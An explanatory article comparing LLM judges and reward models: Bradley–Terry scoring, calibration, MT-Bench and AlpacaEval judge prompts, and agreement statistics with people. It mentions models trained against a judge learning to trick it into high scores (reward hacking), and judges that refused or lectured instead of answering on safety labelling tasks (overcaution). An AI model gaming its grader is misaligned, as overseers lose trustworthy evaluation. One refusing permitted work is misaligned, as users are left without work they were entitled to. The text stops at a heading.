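# Language models as pairwise judges of response quality, and why their scores differ from reward-model scores

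## What are a language model judge and a reward model?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate responses, usually ones written by other language models. It has no special training for this task. A reward model is trained for it, using a large set of recorded choices between responses, and learns to give any response a single number that is higher for responses people prefer. Either one can determine which of two responses to a prompt is better, and developers use both to compare chatbots, pick the best of several drafts and supply the training signal for new models. However, they evaluate responses differently, and the percentages derived from their outputs mean different things.

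### One prompt through both evaluators

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an example that is useful for showing how a judge and a reward model each score responses. A user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in conversation, lists three items that all amount to "the money supply increases". Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B further trained on good conversations, gives three distinct examples: interest rates, inflation and employment.

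The researchers put the conversation and both responses into a single input to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and asked which assistant had answered better. In a few paragraphs, GPT-4 called the LLaMA response repetitive and short of clear examples, called the Vicuna response relevant and accurate, and chose Vicuna. Showing a judge one prompt and two responses is called pairwise comparison, and the judge's final output (first response, second response or tie) is its verdict. A judge can also do pointwise scoring, where it reads a single response and gives it a score, such as a mark out of ten. The two formats usually lead to the same pick. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted several judges' pointwise scores into picks in *JudgeStealer*, and these matched the judges' direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average.

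A reward model would score the same two responses in separate passes. In one pass, it takes the conversation with the LLaMA response as input and returns a score, perhaps 0.5. In the other, it takes the conversation with the Vicuna response and returns perhaps 1.5. Ordinary code then compares the scores and selects the response with the higher one.

A reward model scores each response in a separate pass, so the order of the responses doesn't affect their scores. A judge reads both responses together, so their order can affect its verdict. Ranking ten responses takes ten reward-model scores, or 45 judge verdicts if every pair is compared. The judge also gives reasons, which a reward model usually does not. A user can change a judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt, while a reward model's criteria come from its training data, as Sun and colleagues point out.

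### Why people wanted automatic evaluation

People can also judge responses, and their judgments remain the standard for both kinds of evaluator, but collecting them is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 expert labelers, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on 80 questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts a smaller commercial contract for human preference data at roughly $500,000, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks.

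Cheaper automatic metrics have existed for decades. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference answer. This is reasonable when there is close to one right wording, but a question about daily life and the money supply has many good answers, and two of them may share few phrases. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes these metrics as often correlating weakly with human judgment on complex or creative tasks, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) states that they can miss whether a response is correct or follows its instructions.

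Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which is that they measure knowledge and leave out most of what makes a response useful. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Zheng and colleagues measured 47.0% for LLaMA-13B and only 37.3% for a smaller Vicuna model that had trained on about 3,000 selected conversations. When GPT-4 marked the two models' open-ended answers out of ten, the order reversed: 2.61 for LLaMA and 5.95 for Vicuna. (The second pair of numbers is only as good as GPT-4's marking, of course. But people, too, often disliked the answers of the untuned LLaMA models.)

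### Preference data

Developers use preference data to train the reward model and to check the judge's verdicts. Usually, a labeler sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers generally discard that rating and keep only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The preference label records which response counts as better. It can also come from another model or from a correctness check, for example one that pairs a right answer to a mathematics problem with a wrong one.

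Lambert stresses that the label "chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternative, so both responses in a pair can be wrong. People also disagree about which response is better. According to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), this disagreement limits the accuracy anyone can expect on several older preference test sets to 60–70%, so an evaluator that scores 68% on them may have very little room to improve.

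### From labels to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A preference label contains no number, only a winner. The standard way to get from winners to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Reward models express each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing through then gives:

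P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A is the Vicuna response, with a score of 1.5, and B is the LLaMA response, with a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the reward model gives the Vicuna response a 73% chance of being preferred. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. A score of 1.5 alone therefore doesn't show whether the response is good.

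To build a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. They then run it on the chosen and the rejected response of each trio and compute a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

Suppose the labeler chose the Vicuna response. The model had given that outcome a probability of 73%, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the labeler had chosen the LLaMA response, which the model had given 27%, the loss would be about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the whole dataset, without anyone specifying a target score for any response. This pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down, most strongly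 for pairs where the model has the order badly wrong.

The formula always produces a number that looks like a probability, but whether 73% of people would prefer the Vicuna response is an empirical question that depends on the data and how the training went.

### Generative reward models

The distinction between judges that write and reward models that score was never perfectly clear, and it has become less clear over time. A generative reward model is a language model trained to judge by writing a verdict, often after some reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces these models back to LLM judges, for which researchers at first only refined the prompts. Researchers then trained models on examples of good judgments, and more recently used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different judgments and training reinforces the ones that prove right.

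*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that works like an LLM judge but was trained like a reward model. Given a prompt and two responses, it lists the differences between the responses and separates the ones that matter, such as a factual error, from surface features such as length. It turns the important differences into a short list of criteria, checks both responses against each criterion, and then names A or B. The researchers trained it on 50,000 labelled pairs with written evaluations, then on 5,000 harder pairs where any verdict that contradicted the label earned zero reward.

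A researcher can also get a score from such a model without prompting it for one. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher can look up the probability it assigned to the token "A" at the point where it output its verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the logarithm of that probability as the reward.

Authors do not agree on the vocabulary. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms, while *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies judges as a subtype of generative reward models. Chen and colleagues report results separately for prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models. Their distinction is more useful for interpreting scores, because training on preference labels can change what a model's probabilities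 mean, and a prompted judge has had no such training for its task.

### Accuracy, win rate and confidence

Results in this field come as percentages, and at least three different quantities go by that sign.

An evaluator's pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs on which it picks the response with the better label. Lambert and colleagues compute it for reward models by scoring the two responses in each pair separately and counting how often the better-labelled response scores higher. Random guessing gets 50%.

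Win rate is the share of prompts on which an evaluator, human or machine, prefers one system's response to another's. Confidence is the probability that an evaluator assigns to its own choice in a single comparison. For a reward model, it is the Bradley–Terry probability of the higher-scoring response, which is 73% in the example and can never fall below 50%. An LLM judge gives its verdict as text without a probability, so a researcher has to obtain one separately, perhaps by asking the judge to state it or by repeating the question many times and counting the verdicts.

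A system's win rate, the judge's pairwise accuracy, and the judge's confidence in a verdict are only loosely connected. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 prompts and prefers X on 70 of them, so X's win rate is 70%. People label the same pairs and agree with 80 of the verdicts, so the judge's pairwise accuracy is 80%. If the 20 errors split evenly, with ten favoring each system, X's win rate according to the people is also 70%. If 15 of the errors favored X and five favored Y, it is 60%. The judge's accuracy is the same in both cases, and its confidence in any one verdict could be high or low.

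### Calibration

An evaluator's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the evaluator is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that out of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

Checking this takes many verdicts, because a single verdict is either right or wrong. The usual method is to sort verdicts into bands of similar confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy. Here are ten invented verdicts in three bands.

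| Confidence band | Confidence of each verdict | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–60% | 52, 54, 56, 58 | 55% | 3 of 4 | 75% | 20 points |
| 61–80% | 65, 75 | 70% | 1 of 2 | 50% | 20 points |
| 81–100% | 85, 90, 90, 95 | 90% | 3 of 4 | 75% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of the gaps, with each band weighted by its share of the verdicts:

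ECE = (4/10 × 20) + (2/10 × 20) + (4/10 × 15) = 8 + 4 + 6 = 18 points

Averaged over all ten verdicts, this evaluator looks almost perfect: its mean confidence is 72% and its accuracy is 70%. The ECE is large because it ignores the sign of each gap, so the evaluator's underconfidence in the lowest band cannot cancel its overconfidence in the other two. For the same reason, an ECE of 18 points does not reveal which way an evaluator errs. (A real test would need far more than ten verdicts. With four in a band, one lucky guess moves the accuracy by 25 points.)

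Calibration is also different from accuracy. An evaluator that flips a coin and always reports 50% confidence has an expected calibration gap of zero, but it is useless. A more accurate model can also be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a much deeper image classifier was more accurate than a small, older one but far too confident, while the older one's confidence closely tracked its accuracy.

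ECE can also mislead when used to compare evaluators with different accuracy. If two evaluators report 90% confidence in every verdict, but one is right 85% of the time and the other 65%, their ECEs are 5 and 25 percentage points. Yet neither evaluator's confidence helps distinguish its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found this pattern across mainstream language models. More accurate models tended to have lower calibration error (a correlation of −0.67), even when they remained highly overconfident.

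## How was GPT-4 asked to choose between two responses?

Researchers worked out most of the conventions for prompting an LLM judge in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Few people would pick GPT-4 as a judge today, but the prompts written for it are still used. The best known is the one Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench, their set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

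### The MT-Bench prompt

The instructions are roughly 150 words long. They first tell GPT-4 to act as "an impartial judge" and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. They then list six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt doesn't define or weight them, so if one response is more accurate and the other more creative, GPT-4 has to decide which matters more. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that this combines several qualities into one measure.

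Then come three warnings. GPT-4 must not let the order of the responses, their length or the names of the assistants influence it. (The length warning sits awkwardly beside "level of detail", since a more detailed response is usually a longer one.)

There isn't much sign that the warnings worked. The researchers used 80 pairs of very similar answers to test a shorter prompt that left out the instructions about bias and the request for an explanation. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs with the full prompt and 62.5% with the short one, a difference of two pairs. The warning about names didn't stop Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, from favoring whichever response was labeled "Assistant A". Its consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2% when the researchers changed the labels.

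GPT-4 has to write a short explanation before its verdict. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text so far, so this order lets the verdict draw on the comparison made in the explanation. An explanation written afterward could only defend a verdict already given. An earlier judge prompt from the group behind Vicuna put the scores before the reasons.

The verdict is a single letter inside double square brackets: A for the first assistant, B for the second, C for a tie. The brackets let code find the verdict, since a bare letter A could appear anywhere in the text. GPT-4 never broke this format in the tests of answer order. Vicuna-13B, which the researchers also tried as a judge, broke it in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. It often named the better answer in a clear sentence but left out the brackets.

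The user's question and the two responses come after the instructions, with a line marking where each response starts and ends. The model names don't appear.

The human labelers read nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, which makes their votes easier to compare. Unlike GPT-4, they were also asked to use the tie button sparingly.

For follow-up questions, Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns into separate prompts, and GPT-4 confused the two assistants' earlier answers. In one case, a user had asked for five ideas for turning artworks into children's activities, then for a plan for "your second example". One assistant correctly planned an activity around its own second example, a Salvador Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down because the other assistant's second example was the Mona Lisa. Such mix-ups became much rarer when the researchers showed both full conversations in one prompt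 and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

### Example judgments, worked answers and reference answers

Zheng and colleagues tried three additions to the basic prompt, each aimed at a particular weakness.

To make the verdicts more consistent, the researchers tried few-shot prompting. They added three sample judgments to the prompt, one where A is better, one where B is better and one tie. GPT-4's consistency across the two orders rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human labelers stayed about the same. The examples also made each call four times as expensive. GPT-3.5, a weaker OpenAI model, had leaned towards the first response without the examples and leaned towards the second with them. The researchers kept the version without examples as their default.

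The other two additions were for mathematics and reasoning questions, where GPT-4 sometimes judged a wrong answer to be correct even though it could solve the problem on its own. In the answer-first version, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 solved the problem step by step, then compared both responses with its own solution.

This is of limited help because the two responses are already in the prompt when GPT-4 starts solving. One question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The integers run from −14 to 4, so there are 19. Assistant A answered 19, while Assistant B found the right range but counted 20. GPT-4 repeated B's working, including the miscount, and chose B. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it got 19.

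Reference-guided prompting keeps the two responses from influencing GPT-4's own answer to the question. GPT-4 first answers the question in a separate call, without seeing either response. The researchers then paste this answer into the judging prompt as a reference, and GPT-4 checks both responses against it. On a small set of mathematics questions, this cut GPT-4's failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. A wrong reference would mislead the judge, so the method works best on questions that GPT-4 can reliably answer.

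Both ideas are still in use. A judge prompt in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) opens with the MT-Bench role almost word for word, then has the judge write its own answer, whatever the subject, before looking for mistakes in the others. Under its rule for ambiguous requests, asking the user for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) used the stronger model, GPT-5.6, only to write one short reference answer per prompt. Much cheaper models then checked whether each response's final answer agreed with it. The reference costs the same however many responses are checked.

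### Calling the judge twice

The warning about order had so little effect that Zheng and colleagues called the judge twice for each pair, swapping the responses for the second call. They counted a win only if the same response won both times.

In the Federal Reserve example, the LLaMA response is A and the Vicuna response is B in the first call, and the second call swaps them. If GPT-4 outputs B and then A, it has chosen Vicuna twice and Vicuna wins. If it outputs B both times, it has chosen the second position twice and each response once. This is an order flip, which the researchers recorded as a tie.

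A tie recorded because GPT-4 changed its verdict when the responses were swapped is different from a tie that GPT-4 declares. Both get the same label, and how they are counted makes a real difference to the final percentages. Swapping also requires twice as many GPT-4 judgments, and it catches only errors that depend on order. If GPT-4 prefers a padded response in both positions, the mistaken verdict stands.

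An alternative that needs fewer calls is to call the judge once per pair and assign the positions at random. Over hundreds of prompts, a bias towards the first position should then help both systems about equally. Individual verdicts are still as unreliable as before, so this method works for comparing two systems but is much less useful for choosing between two particular responses.

### AlpacaEval and the single-token verdict

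AlpacaEval, another benchmark from 2023, compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Its first version showed GPT-4 the two responses to each instruction in random order and asked it to rank them. Version 2.0, from January 2024, switched the judge to the cheaper GPT-4 Turbo and cut the judge's output to a single token. GPT-4 Turbo also replaced text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline.

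The prompt is very different from the MT-Bench one. It describes the job as building a leaderboard that reflects human preferences. The two responses are labeled "m" and "M", and the judge must output only the label of the better one, with no explanation, quotation marks or spaces. The only criteria are quality and relevance. The prompt doesn't allow ties or warn about length.

The advantage of this design is that it gives a number as well as a choice. Because the judge's verdict is a single token, the software can read the probabilities it assigned to "m" and "M". If "m" has 80% and "M" has 20%, the probabilities show how strongly the judge favors the first model, while its text output would only have been "m".

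The benchmark's win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Suppose there are three instructions, and the judge's probabilities for the tested model are 90%, 60% and 30%. Counting verdicts gives two wins out of three, or 67%, but averaging the probabilities gives 60%, because one of the wins was narrow.

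The same method doesn't work well with the MT-Bench prompt. GPT-4 writes a paragraph before it gives the letter, and that paragraph usually makes clear which response it prefers. The probability of the matching letter will therefore tend to be near 100%, even when the comparison was close. A developer who wants both reasons and a graded preference has to get the number another way, such as running the judge several times.

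AlpacaEval's developers switched to single-token output mainly to save time and money. They reported, with some surprise, that this change and the averaged probabilities also reduced the judge's preference for long responses.

### Two prompts for the same summaries

Other evidence also suggests that the format of a judge prompt can change the results. The AlpacaEval team ran GPT-4 with several groups' judging set-ups and counted how often it preferred the longer response when the lengths clearly differed. It did so 74% of the time with the Vicuna group's scores-first prompt and 60% of the time with another prompt that directly asked which response was better. Crowd workers chose the longer response 64% of the time. The two GPT-4 set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether they randomized the order of the responses, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

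*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaner comparison. The paper introduced DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference labels without first building a separate reward model. It compared DPO mainly with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. One of the tasks was summarizing Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

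The researchers wrote two prompts. In the "simple" prompt, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covers the most important points of the post. With this prompt, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did, so they wrote a "concise" prompt, which added that the summary should leave out unimportant or irrelevant details and that a good summary is "both precise and concise". The prompts were otherwise the same. In both cases GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence comparison, then "A" or "B" on a new line, with no option for a tie.

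To compare GPT-4's judgments with people's, the researchers recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a computer science background, and asked each to judge 25 pairs of summaries. One volunteer finished too late for the analysis. The other 24 supplied 600 judgments, and the researchers dropped the roughly 1% that were ties.

The study compared each of three systems with PPO at temperature 0, the setting at which PPO did best. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words.) The first system was DPO. The second was a supervised model, trained on human-written summaries but not on preferences. The third was PPO at temperature 1, which the researchers included as a weak system. Two people judged each pair for DPO and the weak PPO system, but only one judged each pair for the supervised model, so there is no figure for agreement between people on the supervised model's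 pairs.

| | DPO | Supervised only | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (simple) with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | – | 87% |

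DPO lost to PPO with the simple prompt, 47% to 53%, but won with the concise prompt, 54% to 46%, both narrow margins. The summaries were identical, so the change of prompt changed which method appeared better.

Each figure is based on about 150 distinct pairs, so the standard error is around four points and both figures are consistent with a draw. The seven-point gap between them is more informative because the two prompts covered the same summaries. However, the researchers drew a new random order for every evaluation, which could account for some of the gap.

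In this small sample, the concise prompt brought the DPO win rate closer to the human figure of 58%, but GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly less often than with the simple prompt, 67% against 70%. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate. If all the table's figures cover the same pairs, they imply that about two thirds of GPT-4's disagreements with people favored PPO under the simple prompt, and closer to half did under the concise prompt.

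Better prompt wording also didn't close the whole gap between GPT-4 and people. In all three comparisons and with both prompts, GPT-4 chose the system under test less often than people did. With the concise prompt, the gap was largest for the supervised model, which won 32% of the time when GPT-4 judged and 43% when people did.

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main summarization results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. That seems the right way to choose a prompt, but it means the human study helped to select the prompt as well as validate it, so a fresh set of human judgments would have been a stronger test.

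For chatbot conversations, GPT-4 was asked in a third prompt which response was more helpful, and again had to write a one-sentence comparison before its verdict. Writing the comparison didn't always prevent careless judgments. When one user asked what 7 plus 2 is, the DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the other response, which was just "11", as direct and accurate.

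### Judge prompts in 2025 and 2026

Some recent prompts still resemble those from 2023. *The Weakest Link* (2026) has a judge compare two solutions to a mathematics problem, write two or three sentences of explanation, and finish with "A wins", "B wins" or "Tie". Its criteria are narrower than MT-Bench's. Both solutions have reached the correct answer, so the judge considers only the quality of the reasoning, such as whether the intermediate steps are rigorous and complete.

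The larger change is that many prompts now call for a graded verdict, which separates a clear win from a narrow one. In *VoirDire* (2026), the judge outputs a whole number from 0 to 6. Numbers below 3 mean that response A is better, numbers above 3 mean that B is, and 3 is a tie. A 1 stands for "clearly better" and a 2 for "slightly better". When the responses are very close, the judge should still pick 2 or 4, which keeps 3 for true ties. The rubric also penalizes made-up facts, unsafe advice, and refusing when the user could reasonably expect an answer.

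Other prompts ask the judge how confident it is. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for A, B or a tie, along with a confidence rating. Software enforces the output format, so the verdict doesn't have to be extracted from brackets in the text. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) replaces the verdict with a number between 0 and 1, the probability that response B is better, where 0.5 means the two are about equally good. One version of the prompt forbids reasoning, while another has the judge consider helpfulness, accuracy and clarity first. The judge writes this probability as text. AlpacaEval's number is similar but is computed from the probabilities of the model's tokens, which a written probability need not match.

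Many judges are now reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so the prompt no longer needs to request an explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared Qwen3 judges with reasoning switched on and off, using a larger model's verdicts as the standard. The judges generally matched those verdicts better with reasoning on. The exception was the smallest model, which often skipped the reasoning even when it was supposed to do it.

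Liu and colleagues also added a rule and some formatting safeguards to their prompt because, in early experiments, the models they were training with judges learned to write responses that tricked the judge into giving high scores. The MT-Bench prompt has no such protections, since Zheng and colleagues were evaluating finished models that weren't being trained against the judge.

A set-up from November 2026 combines several of these changes. Subramanian gave GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the same rubric and had them return only a verdict and a probability. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and GPT-5.6 did so both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that a response has failed to follow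 its instructions, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.6%.

Subramanian also tested whether a more detailed rubric helps, using 14 "decision models", which are fast models that answer fixed questions with probabilities and write no text. In one format, the model saw both responses and chose the better one. In the other, it saw one response at a time and answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Six of these questions were standard, covering points such as correctness and completeness, and Haiku 5.5 wrote three to six more for each prompt. The checklist raised accuracy on LLMBar by 8 to 17 points for four of the weaker models. For the five strongest, it was significantly better than choosing between the two responses directly in only one case, on a different test.

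## How often does the judge agree with people?

The most quoted figure, "over 80%" agreement, comes from the study in which Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench. The same study reports 66% for the same judge, questions and people. The two figures differ because of how ties are counted.

### The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena votes

Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B. Each of the 58 labelers judged at least 20 questions, voting first on the opening answers and then on the follow-ups. They didn't know which models had written the answers, and they could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, they could also see a reference solution. They cast about 3,000 votes in total.

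The researchers took another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better response. These voters chose their own questions and were unpaid, so their votes are closer to everyday preferences, but nobody knows how carefully they read the responses.

Agreement here means the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Agreement between people is the same probability for two different randomly chosen people.

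| | All votes, with order flips counted as ties | Only votes where both sides picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first answer: GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| MT-Bench, first answer: two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: two people | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and a user | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 |
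| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

The famous 85% figure comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out 484 of the 1,343 votes on first MT-Bench answers, or 36%. In each of these, the person called a tie, GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the responses swapped places. The two columns together imply that GPT-4 and the person both ended up at "tie" in only about a third of the omitted votes. Two people both did so in just over a quarter of the votes omitted from their comparison. The 85% figure therefore covers only the easier two thirds of the data.

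The 85% figure is right for checking only whether GPT-4 and people favor the same response when both have a clear preference, but the 66% figure is more useful to a developer who needs a usable verdict on every pair.

The right-hand column also makes weak judges look better than they are. Claude-v1 strongly favored whichever response came first, yet by this measure it agreed with 84% of the Chatbot Arena votes, close to GPT-4's 87%. Its verdict often flipped when the responses were swapped, and these flips were counted as ties and excluded. Excluding ties removed more than half of its votes. With all votes counted, Claude-v1 agreed with people 53% of the time and GPT-4 64%.

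### Is human agreement a ceiling?

On the first answers, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than a person does.

If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, two people chosen at random will both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A judge that picks A agrees with 80% of people, which is higher than the human–human agreement rate simply because the judge picked the majority's choice.

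The true ceiling for a judge that gives one verdict per pair is therefore the average share of people who side with the majority. Zheng and colleagues estimated this at 81% with ties and 90% without them, for the first answers. GPT-4's 66% and 85% both fall short, and the gap is much larger when ties count. (The ceiling is a generous one. There were fewer than two votes per pair on average, so each person's own vote weighed heavily in the majority.)

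The study supports the conclusion that GPT-4 predicted one person's vote about as well as another person's vote did. That was an impressive result in 2023 for a judge that costs far less than paying a graduate student to do the same work.

### Agreement depends on the pair

Agreement depends on how evenly matched the two models are, which an average over six models hides. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement on non-tied votes for each pair of models and compared it with the difference between the models' win rates. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were most unequal. Adding a few very weak models could therefore raise a study's average agreement.

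Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, found the same pattern for individual pairs. They took 5,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries from a dataset OpenAI released. For each pair, a person had picked the better summary and marked on a slider how sure they were. GPT-4 then chose between the same two summaries.

| The person thought one summary was | Pairs | GPT-4 chose the same summary |
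|---|---|---|
| possibly better | 1,273 | 61% |
| likely better | 1,227 | 73% |
| very likely better | 964 | 75% |
| definitely better | 1,536 | 81% |
| All pairs | 5,000 | 73% |

On the closest pairs, GPT-4's agreement with the person was only 11 percentage points above chance. A second person might well have disagreed with the first on those pairs too, so the low agreement may not be entirely due to errors by GPT-4. But GPT-4 also disagreed with the person on almost a fifth of the pairs where the person was certain. It was given each pair in only one order, which could explain some of these disagreements.

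In a second set, people had rated each summary separately on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4 picked the higher-rated summary 69% of the time when the ratings were one point apart and 100% of the time when they were six points apart, though only 42 pairs had a six-point gap. The small DPO study of Reddit summaries fits this pattern, since agreement was highest for the weakest system.

Judges agree with people least often when the two responses are similar in quality. This is a problem for developers who use a judge to measure progress, because most pairs comparing this month's model with last month's will be similar in quality.

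### Correcting for chance

Two evaluators can agree often without much skill if they both give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two evaluators would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no better than chance, and negative for worse than chance.

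*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following complicated instructions, shows how much difference correcting for chance can make. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, agreed on 94.5% of the items they judged. However, each judge passed about 90% of items, so the two would agree on about 85% by chance. Their agreement was 9.5 points above chance out of a possible 15, which gives a kappa of about 0.63.

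Using the table's figures for random judges, the same formula gives GPT-4 a rough kappa on MT-Bench of 0.49 for 66% agreement and 0.70 for 85%. So the fact that guessing is easier when ties are left out explains only part of the gap between 66% and 85%.

A judge with high raw agreement can also give badly wrong scores. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task where individual people matched the human majority 98.5% of the time. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and each judge marked the answers "correct" or "incorrect" by comparing them with reference answers.

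Most of the judges had high raw agreement with people, but they differed much more on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that corrects for chance agreement. Llama-3 8B, a small open model, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59. Some judges with high raw agreement gave models scores 10 to 20 points away from human scores.

As with win rates, a judge's errors don't have to cancel out. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of a model's answers and makes no other errors, the model's score rises by 15 points. Most of the judges tended to mark answers correct when in doubt. The best three, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, had a pi in the high 80s on a 100-point scale, but the scores they gave were still off by up to five points.

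### Agreement depends on the task

MT-Bench has only one type of judgment, the overall quality of a chatbot response. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 datasets of human judgments into JUDGE-BENCH, which has more than 70,000 items. They gave 11 models the human labelers' original instructions where these were available. Most of the tasks involve rating or classifying a single text, so the results are better evidence about judging in general than about pairwise comparison.

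For GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, kappa ranged from −0.24 to 0.84. The average over the datasets with categorical labels was 0.28. Here are five of those datasets, with the agreement between individual people and the pooled human labels where the researchers could estimate it.

| Dataset | What people judged | GPT-4o (kappa) | People (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural set | Which response follows the instruction | 0.84 | – |
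| QAGS | Whether a summary is true to its source | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Persona Chat | Replies in a conversation | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Topical Chat | Replies in a conversation | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On QAGS, GPT-4o was practically as good as a person. On Topical Chat it was barely better than chance, although people agreed with each other reasonably well, so the difficulty of the task can't be the whole explanation. Safety judgments were the worst, partly because the models' own safety training made them refuse or lecture instead of answering. (The researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones, which pulls kappa towards zero.)

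All the models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts on tasks with graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models both rely more on surface features, but they call this speculative. A developer choosing a judge for a new task would be wrong to treat any single kappa from this collection as GPT-4o's general reliability.

### Newer judges

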